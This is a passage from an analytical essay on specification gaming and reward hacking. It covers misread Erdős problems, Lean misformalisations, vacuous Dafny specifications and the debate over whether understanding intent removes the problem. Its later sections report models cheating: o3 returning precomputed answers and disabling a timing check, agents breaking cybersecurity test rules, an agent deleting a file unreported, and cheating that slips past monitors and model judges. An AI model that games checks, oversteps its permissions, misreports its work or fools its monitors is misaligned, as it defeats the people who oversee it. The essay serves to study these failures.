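Several of the faults in verified systems involved something outside the program, such as an unreliable network or a dishonest user. A question in pure mathematics involves no such outside factors, and a computer can check a proof completely. So if an AI system's proof is correct but isn't what people wanted, the system must have answered a different question from the one they meant.

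This can happen for three reasons:

- **Honest misreading.** The text has several reasonable readings, and the system takes one that its author did not mean.
- **Accidental weakness.** People write a specification that demands less than they want, and the system satisfies it without any pressure to look for the gap.
- **Rewarded exploitation.** A training process or a search favours a behaviour because the behaviour scores well by using a gap.

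More powerful search would tend to make AI systems exploit gaps in a specification more often when doing so is rewarded, whereas better information would correct an honest misreading. Evidence of rewarded exploitation is therefore the most relevant to a superintelligence.

### Seven hundred questions from Erdős

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems in his papers. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, collects them on a website, which listed 700 as open in December 2025. That month, Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave all 700 to Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini model (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). The problems were written in ordinary mathematical English, not in a formal language.

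Aletheia checked its own answers and put forward 212 as possibly correct. Mathematicians then graded them. Twelve answers were too ambiguous for a verdict, in some cases because the question was open-ended. The other 200 fell into three groups:

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but not for the question that Erdős meant | 50 |
| Correct for the question that Erdős meant | 13 |

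Of the 13, eight repeated solutions already in the literature. The longest and hardest part of the work was finding out whether each correct answer was new and whether it addressed the intended question, rather than checking the mathematics.

Most of the 50 mismatches were honest misreadings. Bloom's website explains which definitions its problems use, but Feng and colleagues had not given Aletheia those explanations. For example, Aletheia confused two kinds of convolution, a way of combining two functions of whole numbers, and a page of definitions would have prevented this. Additive convolution sums over pairs of numbers that add up to n, while Dirichlet convolution sums over pairs that multiply to n. If both functions always equal 1, the additive convolution at 6 is 5, because five ordered pairs of positive numbers add up to 6, and the Dirichlet convolution is 4, because four pairs multiply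 to 6. A theorem about one kind may be trivial for the other.

Other mismatches were accidental: somebody had made a problem too easy by copying it wrongly or leaving out a condition, either on the website or in Erdős's own papers. For Problem 75, the website had copied the wording accurately from one of Erdős's papers, and Aletheia correctly solved the problem as written, which was not trivial. The team discovered that Erdős's own wording was flawed only after consulting outside experts.

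Selection alone can explain why 50 of 63 correct answers miss the point, even if the system has no preference for loopholes. Suppose a tenth of the 700 statements have an easy unintended reading, and the system solves 50 of these 70. The other 630 are real research problems, and it solves only 13 of them. Then 79 per cent of its correct answers miss the intended question, although nine statements in ten were sound. The figure of one tenth is invented, but the effect doesn't depend on it. If tasks are beyond a system's reach as people intend them, but within its reach under a flawed reading, most of its successes will come from flawed readings. People who set a system an extremely ambitious task should therefore be suspicious if it succeeds quickly.

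### What Lean certifies

Mathematicians can remove ambiguity from a question by writing it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A user writes a theorem and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by the rules. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, stress that the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the formal statement matches the English one.

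*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open research conjectures. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalisations, which are formal statements whose meaning differs from that of the informal originals. In 252 of these cases, the informal text was accurate and explicit, and the mistake came from the translation. Nearly half of the 291 misrepresented the original, for instance by leaving out a hypothesis. About another third came from the way Lean defines familiar concepts.

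One of these concerned polynomials with odd coefficients, such as 1 + 3x, whose coefficients are 1 and 3. In Lean, however, every polynomial has an endless list of coefficients, with zeros after the last term, so the list for this one is 1, 3, 0, 0 and so on. A definition in the collection required every number in the list to be odd. Zero is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition, and any theorem that began "for every polynomial with odd coefficients" would have been vacuously true. The corrected definition checks coefficients only up to the polynomial's highest power. The original definition did not pick out the intended polynomials, even though it referred to nothing physical.

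AI provers are good at exposing such mistakes. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove statements in the collection, and when people inspect its results they mainly find misformalisations. This is probably for the same reason as with Aletheia, that a mistaken version of a conjecture is often much easier to settle than the conjecture itself. The maintainers use these results as a warning that a statement may be misformalised. They also add small tests with proofs, and there are now 2,144 of them. A test that 1 + 3x counts as a polynomial with odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition immediately.

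Only some faulty statements are loopholes. The maintainers checked 100 statements from an early release and found at least 14 that were unfaithful to their sources. Of these, three were weaker than intended, four were impossible to prove, and seven differed slightly in meaning but were still at least as hard as the originals.

### Warnings in five benchmarks

Researchers test AI provers on standard sets of problems in Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five of these benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings. This is not the number of faulty problems, because one problem can trigger several warnings and some warnings are false alarms. The checks also covered 13 versions of the benchmarks, many of which share problems.

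The more reliable count is the 398 findings for which the program produced a certificate that a computer can check. These include counterexamples, theorems with contradictory premises, and unsound axioms. In Lean, axioms need no proof, so if the file declares the desired conclusion as an axiom, a prover can cite it. All 199 warnings about axioms came from one benchmark, ProverBench, so the 398 findings do not show that every benchmark is equally unreliable.

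Many of the other warnings concern arithmetic. Lean gives every expression a value, even where it would be undefined in a textbook. Division by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one. As a result, familiar identities can fail. For example, (a − b) + b = a is false for natural numbers in Lean when a is 2 and b is 3, because the left side is 0 + 3, which is 3.

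Sometimes the English problem was already wrong. One problem in ProverBench claims that the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The solution x = 1, y = 4 gives u = 2, but 1 + 2√3 is not a power of 2 + √3. The source had swapped x and u. The correct expression, u + x√3, equals 2 + √3 for this solution, so n = 1.

Faults of this kind lower a prover's score because nobody can prove a false statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 problems with certified faults, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. On another benchmark, ProofNet, repairing statements that were weaker than the originals reduced the scores. A benchmark can contain both sorts of fault, so its overall score could look reasonable while many of its problems are wrong.

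The audit also includes a possible case of rewarded exploitation. In older versions of Lean, a bug allowed a command that searches for useful facts to report success even though the kernel had not checked a finished proof. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 involved this bug. Its developers had trained the model by reinforcement learning, which makes a behaviour more likely if it earns a reward. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained this way will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three proofs are too few to support a claim about every loophole, and the audit does not trace how the model came to use the command. Still, an AI system produced proofs that benefited from a bug of the same type as the one in IronFleet's build program, which accepted any program after the prover crashed.

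### What did a machine prove about problem 124?

In November 2025 Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 124. Published accounts disagree about what it proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Aristotle exploited a misformalisation, a version of the problem weaker than Erdős intended. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the formal statement did contain an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof never used it.

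The problem starts with a few different whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to 1 or more. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once. There are two versions:

- In the easier version, the powers of each base start with d⁰, which is 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the available numbers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on.
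- In the harder version, the powers start with dᵏ for some k of at least 1, so there are no 1s. The bases must also have no common factor.

The easier version has a short proof. Put all the available powers in increasing order, and let x be the next one on the list. For each base d, the powers below x are 1, d, d² and so on up to dᵐ⁻¹, where dᵐ is the first power that is at least x. Their sum is

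(dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1)

Adding this up over all the bases shows that the smaller powers total at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. Suppose the powers before x can make every number from 0 up to their total, T. Adding x to each of these numbers gives every number from x to T + x. Since T is at least x − 1, there is no gap between the two ranges. Repeating this step for each power in turn reaches every whole number.

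Without the 1s, the argument fails at its first step, because the smallest available number for the bases 3, 4 and 7 is then 3, and 1 and 2 cannot be made.

Bloom explained the history in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, an online discussion opened by Nguyễn (2025). Erdős had published the harder version with three co-authors in 1996, and the easier one by himself in two problem collections in 1997. Bloom considered Aristotle's proof correct for the easier version, but it appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. He speculated that Erdős might have meant to pose the harder version in 1997 too, but misstated it. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page of the Formal Conjectures collection, now states the two versions as separate theorems and credits Aristotle with only the easier one.

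Aristotle therefore proved the easier problem as Erdős had published it. The Lean statement's extra hypothesis was a harmless fault, because a proof that doesn't use a hypothesis also works without it. If anyone left out something important, it was Erdős, 28 years earlier. It is misleading to say that Aristotle "exploited" this accidental weakness, since nothing in these accounts suggests that it saw both versions and chose between them.

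### When people check the statement first

Other results show that people can state a mathematical question well enough for a machine's answer to settle it. The Jacobian conjecture is the claim that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches space, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses it. In 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used the AI model Claude Fable to find a counterexample in three or more dimensions. The Formal Conjectures collection already contained a formal version of the conjecture, and a Lean proof confirmed that the counterexample refutes it. The collection also already contained a statement of the Hopf problem, the question of whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, and a Lean proof confirmed Alpöge's solution against that statement.

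These statements are short, and their terms have had standard definitions for decades. Contributors also wrote the formal versions before anyone knew the answers, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit the proofs. Few software specifications have either advantage, and an order to a superintelligence about the physical world would have neither.

Even a carefully prepared problem statement can be broader than the question some people care about. The official statement of the Navier–Stokes prize problem, which concerns the equations that describe the flow of fluids, lists four alternatives. OpenAI proved two of them by showing that solutions can break down in finite time if an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof does not settle what happens without a force, so someone curious only about unforced fluids would still lack an answer. The official statement included the forced cases from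 the start, so this is not a loophole in the sense of a behaviour that defeats the specification's purpose.

Selecting problems carefully also seems to help. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a test of 68 problems that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 for their interest and difficulty, and an AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Of five systems with a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two problems (3 per cent). The evidence is indirect, but if many of the statements had flaws that were easy to exploit, systems that could submit any valid proof or disproof would probably have settled more.

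### Verified programs that guarantee little

Programmers face the same problem without decades of shared definitions to rely on. In Dafny, a language for verified programs, a programmer can add an "ensures" clause that states what must be true of a program's result, and the verifier tries to prove that the program always meets it. Without this clause, the verifier still checks other things, such as whether the program finishes, but it proves nothing general about the output.

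Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced a published method in which a language model writes Dafny programs, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model. They ran it on three collections of small coding tasks and examined the properties the verifier had to prove.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that the verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
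| Accepted programs with any "ensures" clause | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with an "ensures" clause that refers to the separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, the verifier accepted nearly every program, but almost 95 per cent of the accepted programs guaranteed nothing in an "ensures" clause. The cause was an accidental weakness in the prompt, whose worked example had no "ensures" clause. Vempaty and colleagues had copied that example from the original method. It listed expected outputs for some test cases instead, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues blame the habit of reporting a single acceptance rate, not the method.

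A clause can state a useful guarantee without referring to anything in the specification, as "the result is twice x" does, so the 1.9 per cent in the last row of the table is not the share of programs with a meaningful guarantee. The 5.3 per cent is a better upper limit on that share, because the other programs have no "ensures" clause at all.

Vempaty and colleagues built their own system, which rejects any program whose "ensures" clauses never mention the specification, but a program that does mention it can still be wrong. In their example, the task is to find the largest number in a list, and the specification defines a predicate, MaxCorrect, that is true of any result of at least zero. A program that always returns 0 would pass, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

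In tests of this system on two sets of tasks, 11.5 and 14.8 per cent of the verified programs failed hidden tests. If the tests, the verifier and the translation into the final programming language were all correct, the specifications for those programs must have failed to capture the tasks. The rest passed, so the model usually specified a small, familiar programming task well enough for the tests. Nobody rewarded the model for weak specifications, and training that did so might have produced many more of them.

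### When a gap earns a reward

The key-value store that regenerated its test values instead of storing them is a clear case of a search rewarding a program for exploiting its test. Suppose a test writes a million values of one kilobyte each. A store that works as intended has to keep about a gigabyte, while a program that copies the test's method of generating values can reproduce them from a few bytes. The search was for the fastest program, so every gain in speed made it more likely to select a program like this.

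Krentsel and colleagues classify this as reward hacking, meaning that the search selected a program because its bad behaviour improved the score. Their definition does not require the agent to know what people want from a store, so it also covers systems that are unaware they are cheating.

Reinforcement learning can produce the same result gradually. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small open model to complete programs in Dafny. The model received a specification and tried to write the missing code. It earned a full reward if the program verified and a partial reward if it only compiled. After 430 steps, the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent of the maximum.

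Tan then read the model's answers to five of these tasks. One, Cowbell Packing, called for a calculation from two numbers and a list, but its "ensures" clause required only that the result be at least zero. The model's program set the result to 0 and stopped. Whoever prepared the task had accidentally written a weak specification, and training rewarded the model for meeting it without doing the calculation. As training went on, the model's answers became shorter and settled into fixed patterns.

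A second task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification contained a function that already computed the answer, ab − a − b + 1, and the model's program just called this function. Tan also classes this as specification hacking, but it is a different kind of failure, because a farmer using the program would get the correct area (12 for a field of 5 by 4). The program defeated only Tan's purpose, which was to train a model to work out programs for itself. Whether a behaviour counts as a loophole therefore depends on whose intent the specification was meant to express.

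Five tasks cannot show how much of the rise in reward came from weak specifications. To get a better set, Tan took a wider collection of 2,334 tasks and removed those that had unfaithful specifications, had obvious answers or were very easy, which left 1,149. In a new training run, the average reward on held-out tasks started at 0.3 per cent, peaked at 24.7 per cent and ended at 9.7 per cent.

We would expect these lower figures if the first model had gained much of its reward from weak specifications. But the filter also removed easy tasks, the new tasks came from more varied sources, and the model had to answer in a different format. Any of these changes could have lowered the reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of specification hacking. The filter relied on another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to judge how faithfully each formal specification expressed the English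 description of the task.

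## Does a machine that understands what we mean remove the problem?

The small model that answered Cowbell Packing with a zero may have had little idea what the task's author wanted, but a superintelligence would know. It could predict which objects people would call paperclips and which they would argue about, and it would know that nobody who orders paperclips wants the factory's wiring stripped. A human assistant asked to "get some paperclips" comes back with a box without needing a formula. If a superintelligence understands people at least as well as the assistant does, it may seem that only stupid machines need a complete specification, and that they are not dangerous.

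### Loosemore's contradiction

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) presents the most forceful version of this objection. In the title's scenario, a computer programmed to maximize human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip. Loosemore asks how a system could be clever enough to overpower humanity and still think that benevolence might mean forcing this on people. If a person proposed the drip, most of us would question their sanity.

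Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence whose goal depends on a neural network that recognizes smiling faces, and which fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of them. Bill Hibbard replied that such a system would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky answered that even a million training pictures might not teach the network to exclude molecular smiley faces. The rest of the system could distinguish them from human smiles, but its goal would still depend on what the network classifies as a smile.

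Loosemore suggests adding code that checks the system's plans against what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky agrees that a check is a good idea, but warns that a system told to maximize the programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore finds this odd, because a system that has to ask before it acts would have to ask before rewiring anybody. They are discussing different specifications, since Yudkowsky's system is told to maximize satisfaction and Loosemore's is told to take no action without prior approval. Loosemore's rule is much safer, but an engineer still has to decide what counts as an action. If talking to the programmers does not count, the system could talk them into approving its plans.

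His main argument is against what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, the assumption that a system never questions a conclusion once it has reached it. A superintelligence would know that some of its symbols apply to the world unclearly, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it has to cut its searches short. Knowing this, it could not consistently dismiss its makers' protests that the drip is a mistake. Loosemore expects a system designed with this contradiction to notice it and modify itself to be safe.

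This confuses a mistake in the machine's reasoning with a mistake in its goal. Suppose an engineer wants paperclips, but the machine's goal is to raise the count on its light-beam sensor, and it plans to breed moths and send them through the beam. When she protests that moths are not paperclips, the machine can agree, because its plan relies only on moths raising the count. If it doubts its own reasoning, it will check again whether they would, and they would. Her protest is good evidence of what she wants, but it gives the machine a reason to change the plan only if its goal refers to what she wants.

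Loosemore also proposes a design in which many weak constraints influence each decision, so no single statement of the goal can ruin everything. He counts the roughly seven billion humans as working examples of this design and says there are no working examples of the logical machines in the frightening stories. Language models resemble his design more than they resemble those machines, though the match is not exact. Their knowledge is spread across billions of numbers, and they do not choose each word by calculating the utility of the result. Their behavior is therefore some evidence about whether his kind of design avoids the problem.

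### A goal that comes before the understanding

In 2013, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered an earlier statement of Loosemore's objection with the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care.

Bensinger argues that programmers have to give the first version of the system a goal when it is still too simple to understand a sentence such as "be friendly". They therefore use some sign of friendliness that it can recognize. As the system becomes more intelligent, it learns exactly where this sign differs from what they meant, but nothing in its program makes it prefer what they meant. They could tell it to adopt the right goal once it is clever enough, but they would have to express "the right goal" in terms that the early system can use. A superintelligence could advise them on this, but they need the advice before one exists.

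MIRI's research agenda used contraception to illustrate how a machine could understand what its designers meant without wanting it (quoted in Barnett, 2023, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*). Natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to children, but people who learn this do not decide that contraceptives are abhorrent.

The comparison shows that a system can understand an intent without sharing it, but not how often this will happen. Bensinger's argument also assumes that programmers write the goal before the system understands language. But developers of language models first train a model on a vast amount of text, until it can discuss what people want in some detail, and only then train it to behave in particular ways.

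### Did GPT-4 solve part of the problem?

Barnett agrees that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. His argument is about a separate task, producing an explicit function that people can consult and that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. Understanding alone does not provide this, because a system that understands might lie or stay silent. But GPT-4 usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it generally did what people meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett expected that people could soon describe an outcome to a model, ask whether it was good, and use the answer.

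Barnett argued that MIRI had treated this task as difficult. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares used an example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at tasks like filling the cauldron, so he thought MIRI should conclude that alignment was easier than it had supposed.

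Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into the AI's preferences. He said he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences.

Another reply in the discussion was that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what is good. That takes very little code, but nobody thinks it solves alignment. A defender of Barnett's view responded that a stranger on the phone would be slow and would lack context, whereas a language model could be part of the system and share its knowledge.

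Soares thought that sensible answers to moral dilemmas were the wrong test, because it is easy to know whom to call when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He thought the hard part was to name a goal that stays good when a superintelligence pursues it as far as it can. He doubted that ordinary people could do this directly either, but accepted that careful people might do it indirectly, by having the system work out what they would want, which is one form of learning goals from people.

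Another reply was that better understanding makes the right goal easier to express but can do the same for wrong goals, so it may not make training more likely to produce the right one. Suppose training favours goals that a system can express briefly in terms of its world model, with each extra bit halving a goal's chance. If the intended goal takes 102 bits and a rival takes 100, the intended goal is a quarter as likely as the rival. A better world model might shorten them to 12 and 10 bits, but the intended goal would still be a quarter as likely.

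Barnett is right, and his point matters to requirements engineers because it helps with omissions, for which they had no general solution. An engineer who forgets to forbid stripping the wiring can now ask a language model whether a plan is acceptable, and the model will probably flag the wiring. Soares's doubt remains for unfamiliar outcomes that a superintelligence might produce, some of which people have never considered.

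### Knowing, wanting and pointing

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three achievements:

- **Knowing the intent.** The system can predict what people would accept and what they would reject.
- **Having the intent as a goal.** The system acts to fulfil the intent, even when something else would earn a higher score.
- **Being able to point to the intent.** People can pick out what represents the intent in the system, and make a goal or a test refer to that and not to something similar.

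A model's good answers to questions are evidence that it contains knowledge of what people intend, but much weaker evidence that people can pick out that intent for it to follow. Suppose the engineer asks a model whether a plan is what she wants. Its answer might reflect what she would want if she knew all the facts, what she is likely to say when she sees the plan, or whatever answer earned a reward in training. These are the same for an ordinary plan but differ for one that looks excellent to her and has a hidden defect, so she would need cases of the second kind to tell which of the three she has been getting.

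One participant in the debate over Barnett's post asked how anyone could know that a model only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. The question is fair because nobody can yet read a model's goals directly. The best available evidence is how models behave when they know what people intend and could score better by ignoring it.

### Models that cheat and say so

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports such cases. In one, METR, which tests AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3's program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the grading software had already calculated, and returned it. The program also disabled the command that made the timer wait for the work to finish, so it appeared almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention,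 and o3 answered no each time.

METR also tried adding instructions to another task, with 20 attempts for each version. The resulting table, which Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces, gives the share of attempts in which o3 planned to cheat:

| Added to the prompt | Attempts with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods that the designer likely intended | 95% |
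| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The results will help researchers to fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The rise from 80 to 95 per cent amounts to only three attempts, so it does not show that asking for the intended method increased cheating. But o3 kept cheating in most attempts, whatever instruction it was given. These tasks were unusual, since METR found cheating in only 0.7 per cent of o3's attempts across its larger set of software tasks. METR adds that o3 may have interpreted the tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions were welcome, and that on some tasks o3 consistently described its shortcuts as what the user wanted.

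An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research separates knowledge from motive more directly. As Rogero describes it, the researchers trained o3 to hold certain beliefs about what users and developers wanted and about what the grading software would reward, then looked at cases where the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and more so as training progressed. Explaining the intent more clearly would not have fixed this, because the researchers had already given the model that information.

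Newer models show a similar pattern. Britain's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating in its cybersecurity tests if it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions to them. Other cases are less clear. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that models called their cheating wrong less than half the time when testers asked afterwards. The rest of the time, they may not have recognized it as wrong or may not have admitted it.

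Instructions can help, though. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. A prompt that listed the forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. This suggests that the models were not simply indifferent to instructions, but knowing the rules was not enough to stop the cheating, since eight models still passed some tasks that way.

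### What the low rates show

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published much more encouraging results for some models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent, and its newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

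These results support the optimists. Very capable models can follow the intent of ordinary tasks almost every time, so high capability does not by itself produce frequent cheating. The low rates also suggest that Loosemore was partly right, because a system without an explicit formula for its goal can consider many unstated wishes at once.

The high rates are harder to interpret. In one scenario, an agent freeing space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent might have known that the other team needed the file, or it might never have checked. A count of bad outcomes includes both failures of knowledge and failures of motive, so the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent does not measure how much the models' motives differ.

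Low cheating rates on familiar tasks are also weak evidence of how a superintelligence would use the options it has. Rogero describes a benchmark on which models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions, and finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. METR adds that if developers penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, training discourages cheating but also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. In 2025 it therefore advised people to look harder for subtle cheating if obvious cheating stopped.

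### "Can you produce paperclips?"

Kaindl and Ferdigg considered how to communicate a specification as well as how to write one. They suggested using speech act theory, which the philosopher John Searle helped to develop. A speech act is an action a person performs by saying something, such as asking a question or making a request or a promise. An engineer could remove the ambiguity of "Can you produce paperclips?" by labelling it "Question" or "Request".

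Present language models usually do not need a label that marks a sentence as a question, a request or some other act, because the situation makes the speaker's purpose clear. The label could still be useful where a wrong guess would do serious damage, as when a manager asks "Could we close the Leeds factory?" But it would not specify how many paperclips to make or what may be sacrificed to make them.

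A request can fail even when the listener understands it perfectly. Searle analysed a request as an attempt to get somebody to do something, and an attempt can fail. So, as Kaindl and Ferdigg warned, no specification helps if the system is unwilling to follow it. METR's results suggest that a system could become unwilling without malice, if training gives it a stronger tendency to do something else, such as raise its score.

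### Specifications in ordinary English

Companies now write specifications for their models in English and use them in training. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. The models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value. OpenAI removed much of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgement for cases that instructions do not cover.

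Anthropic published a constitution of about 23,000 words for its Claude models in January 2026. Much of it explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. Knowing the reasons helps with cases that nobody foresaw. For example, a guard who knows that a park bans vehicles to keep it quiet can decide sensibly about Fuller's truck on its pedestal without having to argue about what counts as a vehicle.

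"Be faithful to what people intend" is an odd specification in Jackson's terms. A specification normally describes the machine's own behaviour, so engineers can check whether the machine meets it without knowing what the customer wanted. This one refers to people's intent, so it omits nothing they intend, but nobody can tell whether a system satisfies it without first finding out what they intended. The engineer no longer has to foresee every case, but she now depends on the model's judgement in the cases she did not foresee.

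In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined how well earlier documents of this kind guide models. They generated more than 300,000 requests, each forcing a choice between two values a model is supposed to respect. For example, a model may have to assume that users mean well and also avoid helping anyone do harm, and these values conflict when a request could come from either a well-meaning user or a malicious one. They gave the requests to twelve models from four companies and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value.

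The models' behaviour diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases, and the researchers reported thousands of direct contradictions or ambiguities in the specifications. Divergence between different companies' models proves little by itself, because the companies train them to different standards, so the researchers also checked OpenAI's models against OpenAI's document. Frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common for requests on which models disagreed strongly. When three language models judged whether answers complied with the document, they agreed only moderately.

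The counts show that capable readers can know a text well and still disagree about what it requires. Greater intelligence would not necessarily settle such a disagreement if the company had never decided which value should take priority. These requests were designed to be difficult, so the counts don't measure how often ordinary users run into a conflict.

### Predicates in English, judged by a model

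A hybrid approach keeps the logic but writes its predicates in English. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, describe specifications for AI agents in which a language model decides whether a predicate such as "busy intersection" or "rotten food" applies. An engineer can then write

G(BusyIntersection → Yield)

The logic fixes how the parts of the sentence fit together, and the model decides which intersections are busy. It can consider context, since traffic that would make an intersection busy at 2 a.m. might be light for rush hour. The model can also write a small program to test whether an intersection is busy, instead of judging each case itself.

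A model trained on both images and text can use an informal rule for recognizing a leg, so the designation now works for the machine as well as for the human reader. This solves much of the problem with Salay and Czarnecki's formula for pedestrians. The model can also judge sensibly whether a plastic or worn-out paperclip counts as a paperclip, without a definition that covers either case.

A specification can still leave out something important. In one of Barke and Murali's examples, a specification requires an agent to read an email and then reply to it. An agent that reads the email, leaks a password and then replies satisfies this, because no predicate mentions passwords. They suggest forbidding everything that the specification does not explicitly allow. Somebody also has to decide how to turn the agent's behaviour into a list of events. If an agent lends a file to a helper, one record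 might list the file's release before the helper starts, and another might list it after the helper finishes. A rule that nobody may acquire a file twice without a release in between could be satisfied in one record and broken in the other.

The judge's verdicts may also be inconsistent. Suppose the engineer adds the axiom that rotten food is never safe to eat, and the model, asked separately, says that a certain cheese is rotten and that it is safe. The specification now contains a contradiction, and in standard logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, including "this cheese may be served". Barke and Murali write that language models have made predicates easy to evaluate but difficult to trust. They discuss using probabilities, or rules that new evidence can override, but they know of no general framework that combines such methods for fallible predicates. Their essay sets out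 a research programme and reports no experiments.

Jackson's formula shows why trust matters. Let Judged(x) mean that the model accepts x as a paperclip. For every object x:

- R: Ship(x) → Paperclip(x)
- S: Ship(x) → Judged(x)
- E: Judged(x) → Paperclip(x)

E and S entail R, so the factory ships only paperclips if the judge never accepts anything else. If the judge wrongly accepts even one other kind of object, E is false, and a system that gains by shipping cheap objects has a reason to look for one. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the cheap imitations that the system might design, and that its errors are independent. If the system tries 100 designs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The system can then make millions of copies of that design. A judge that rejects 99 per cent of imitations would be excellent for inspecting an ordinary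 factory's output, but it is not enough when the system can search for the imitations it accepts.

Researchers already rely on judges of this kind when they use language models to decide whether an AI agent cheated. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. METR compared a monitor with a search for suspiciously high scores on one set of runs. Together they found five real cases of cheating, of which the monitor missed one and the search missed two. It can also be unclear whether something counts as cheating. In one task, agents often tried to read an answer key that did not exist, and METR counted this as cheating but was not sure that it was.

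METR also warns that training a system against a judge can teach it to convince the judge instead of doing what people want. A more capable judge would be harder to fool, but even one that understands the intent perfectly could give false verdicts. Its engineers therefore also need to know whether it is trying to report the truth.

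## What can be done if no specification is complete?

An engineer who cannot complete her specification can still change how the system uses it. She could design the system to treat the specification as evidence of what she wants, or to pursue it less aggressively. She could demand a proof of safety before the system acts, or keep correcting the specification while the system runs. She could also write requirements for the superintelligence itself, as Kaindl and Ferdigg proposed.

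### Treating the stated goal as evidence

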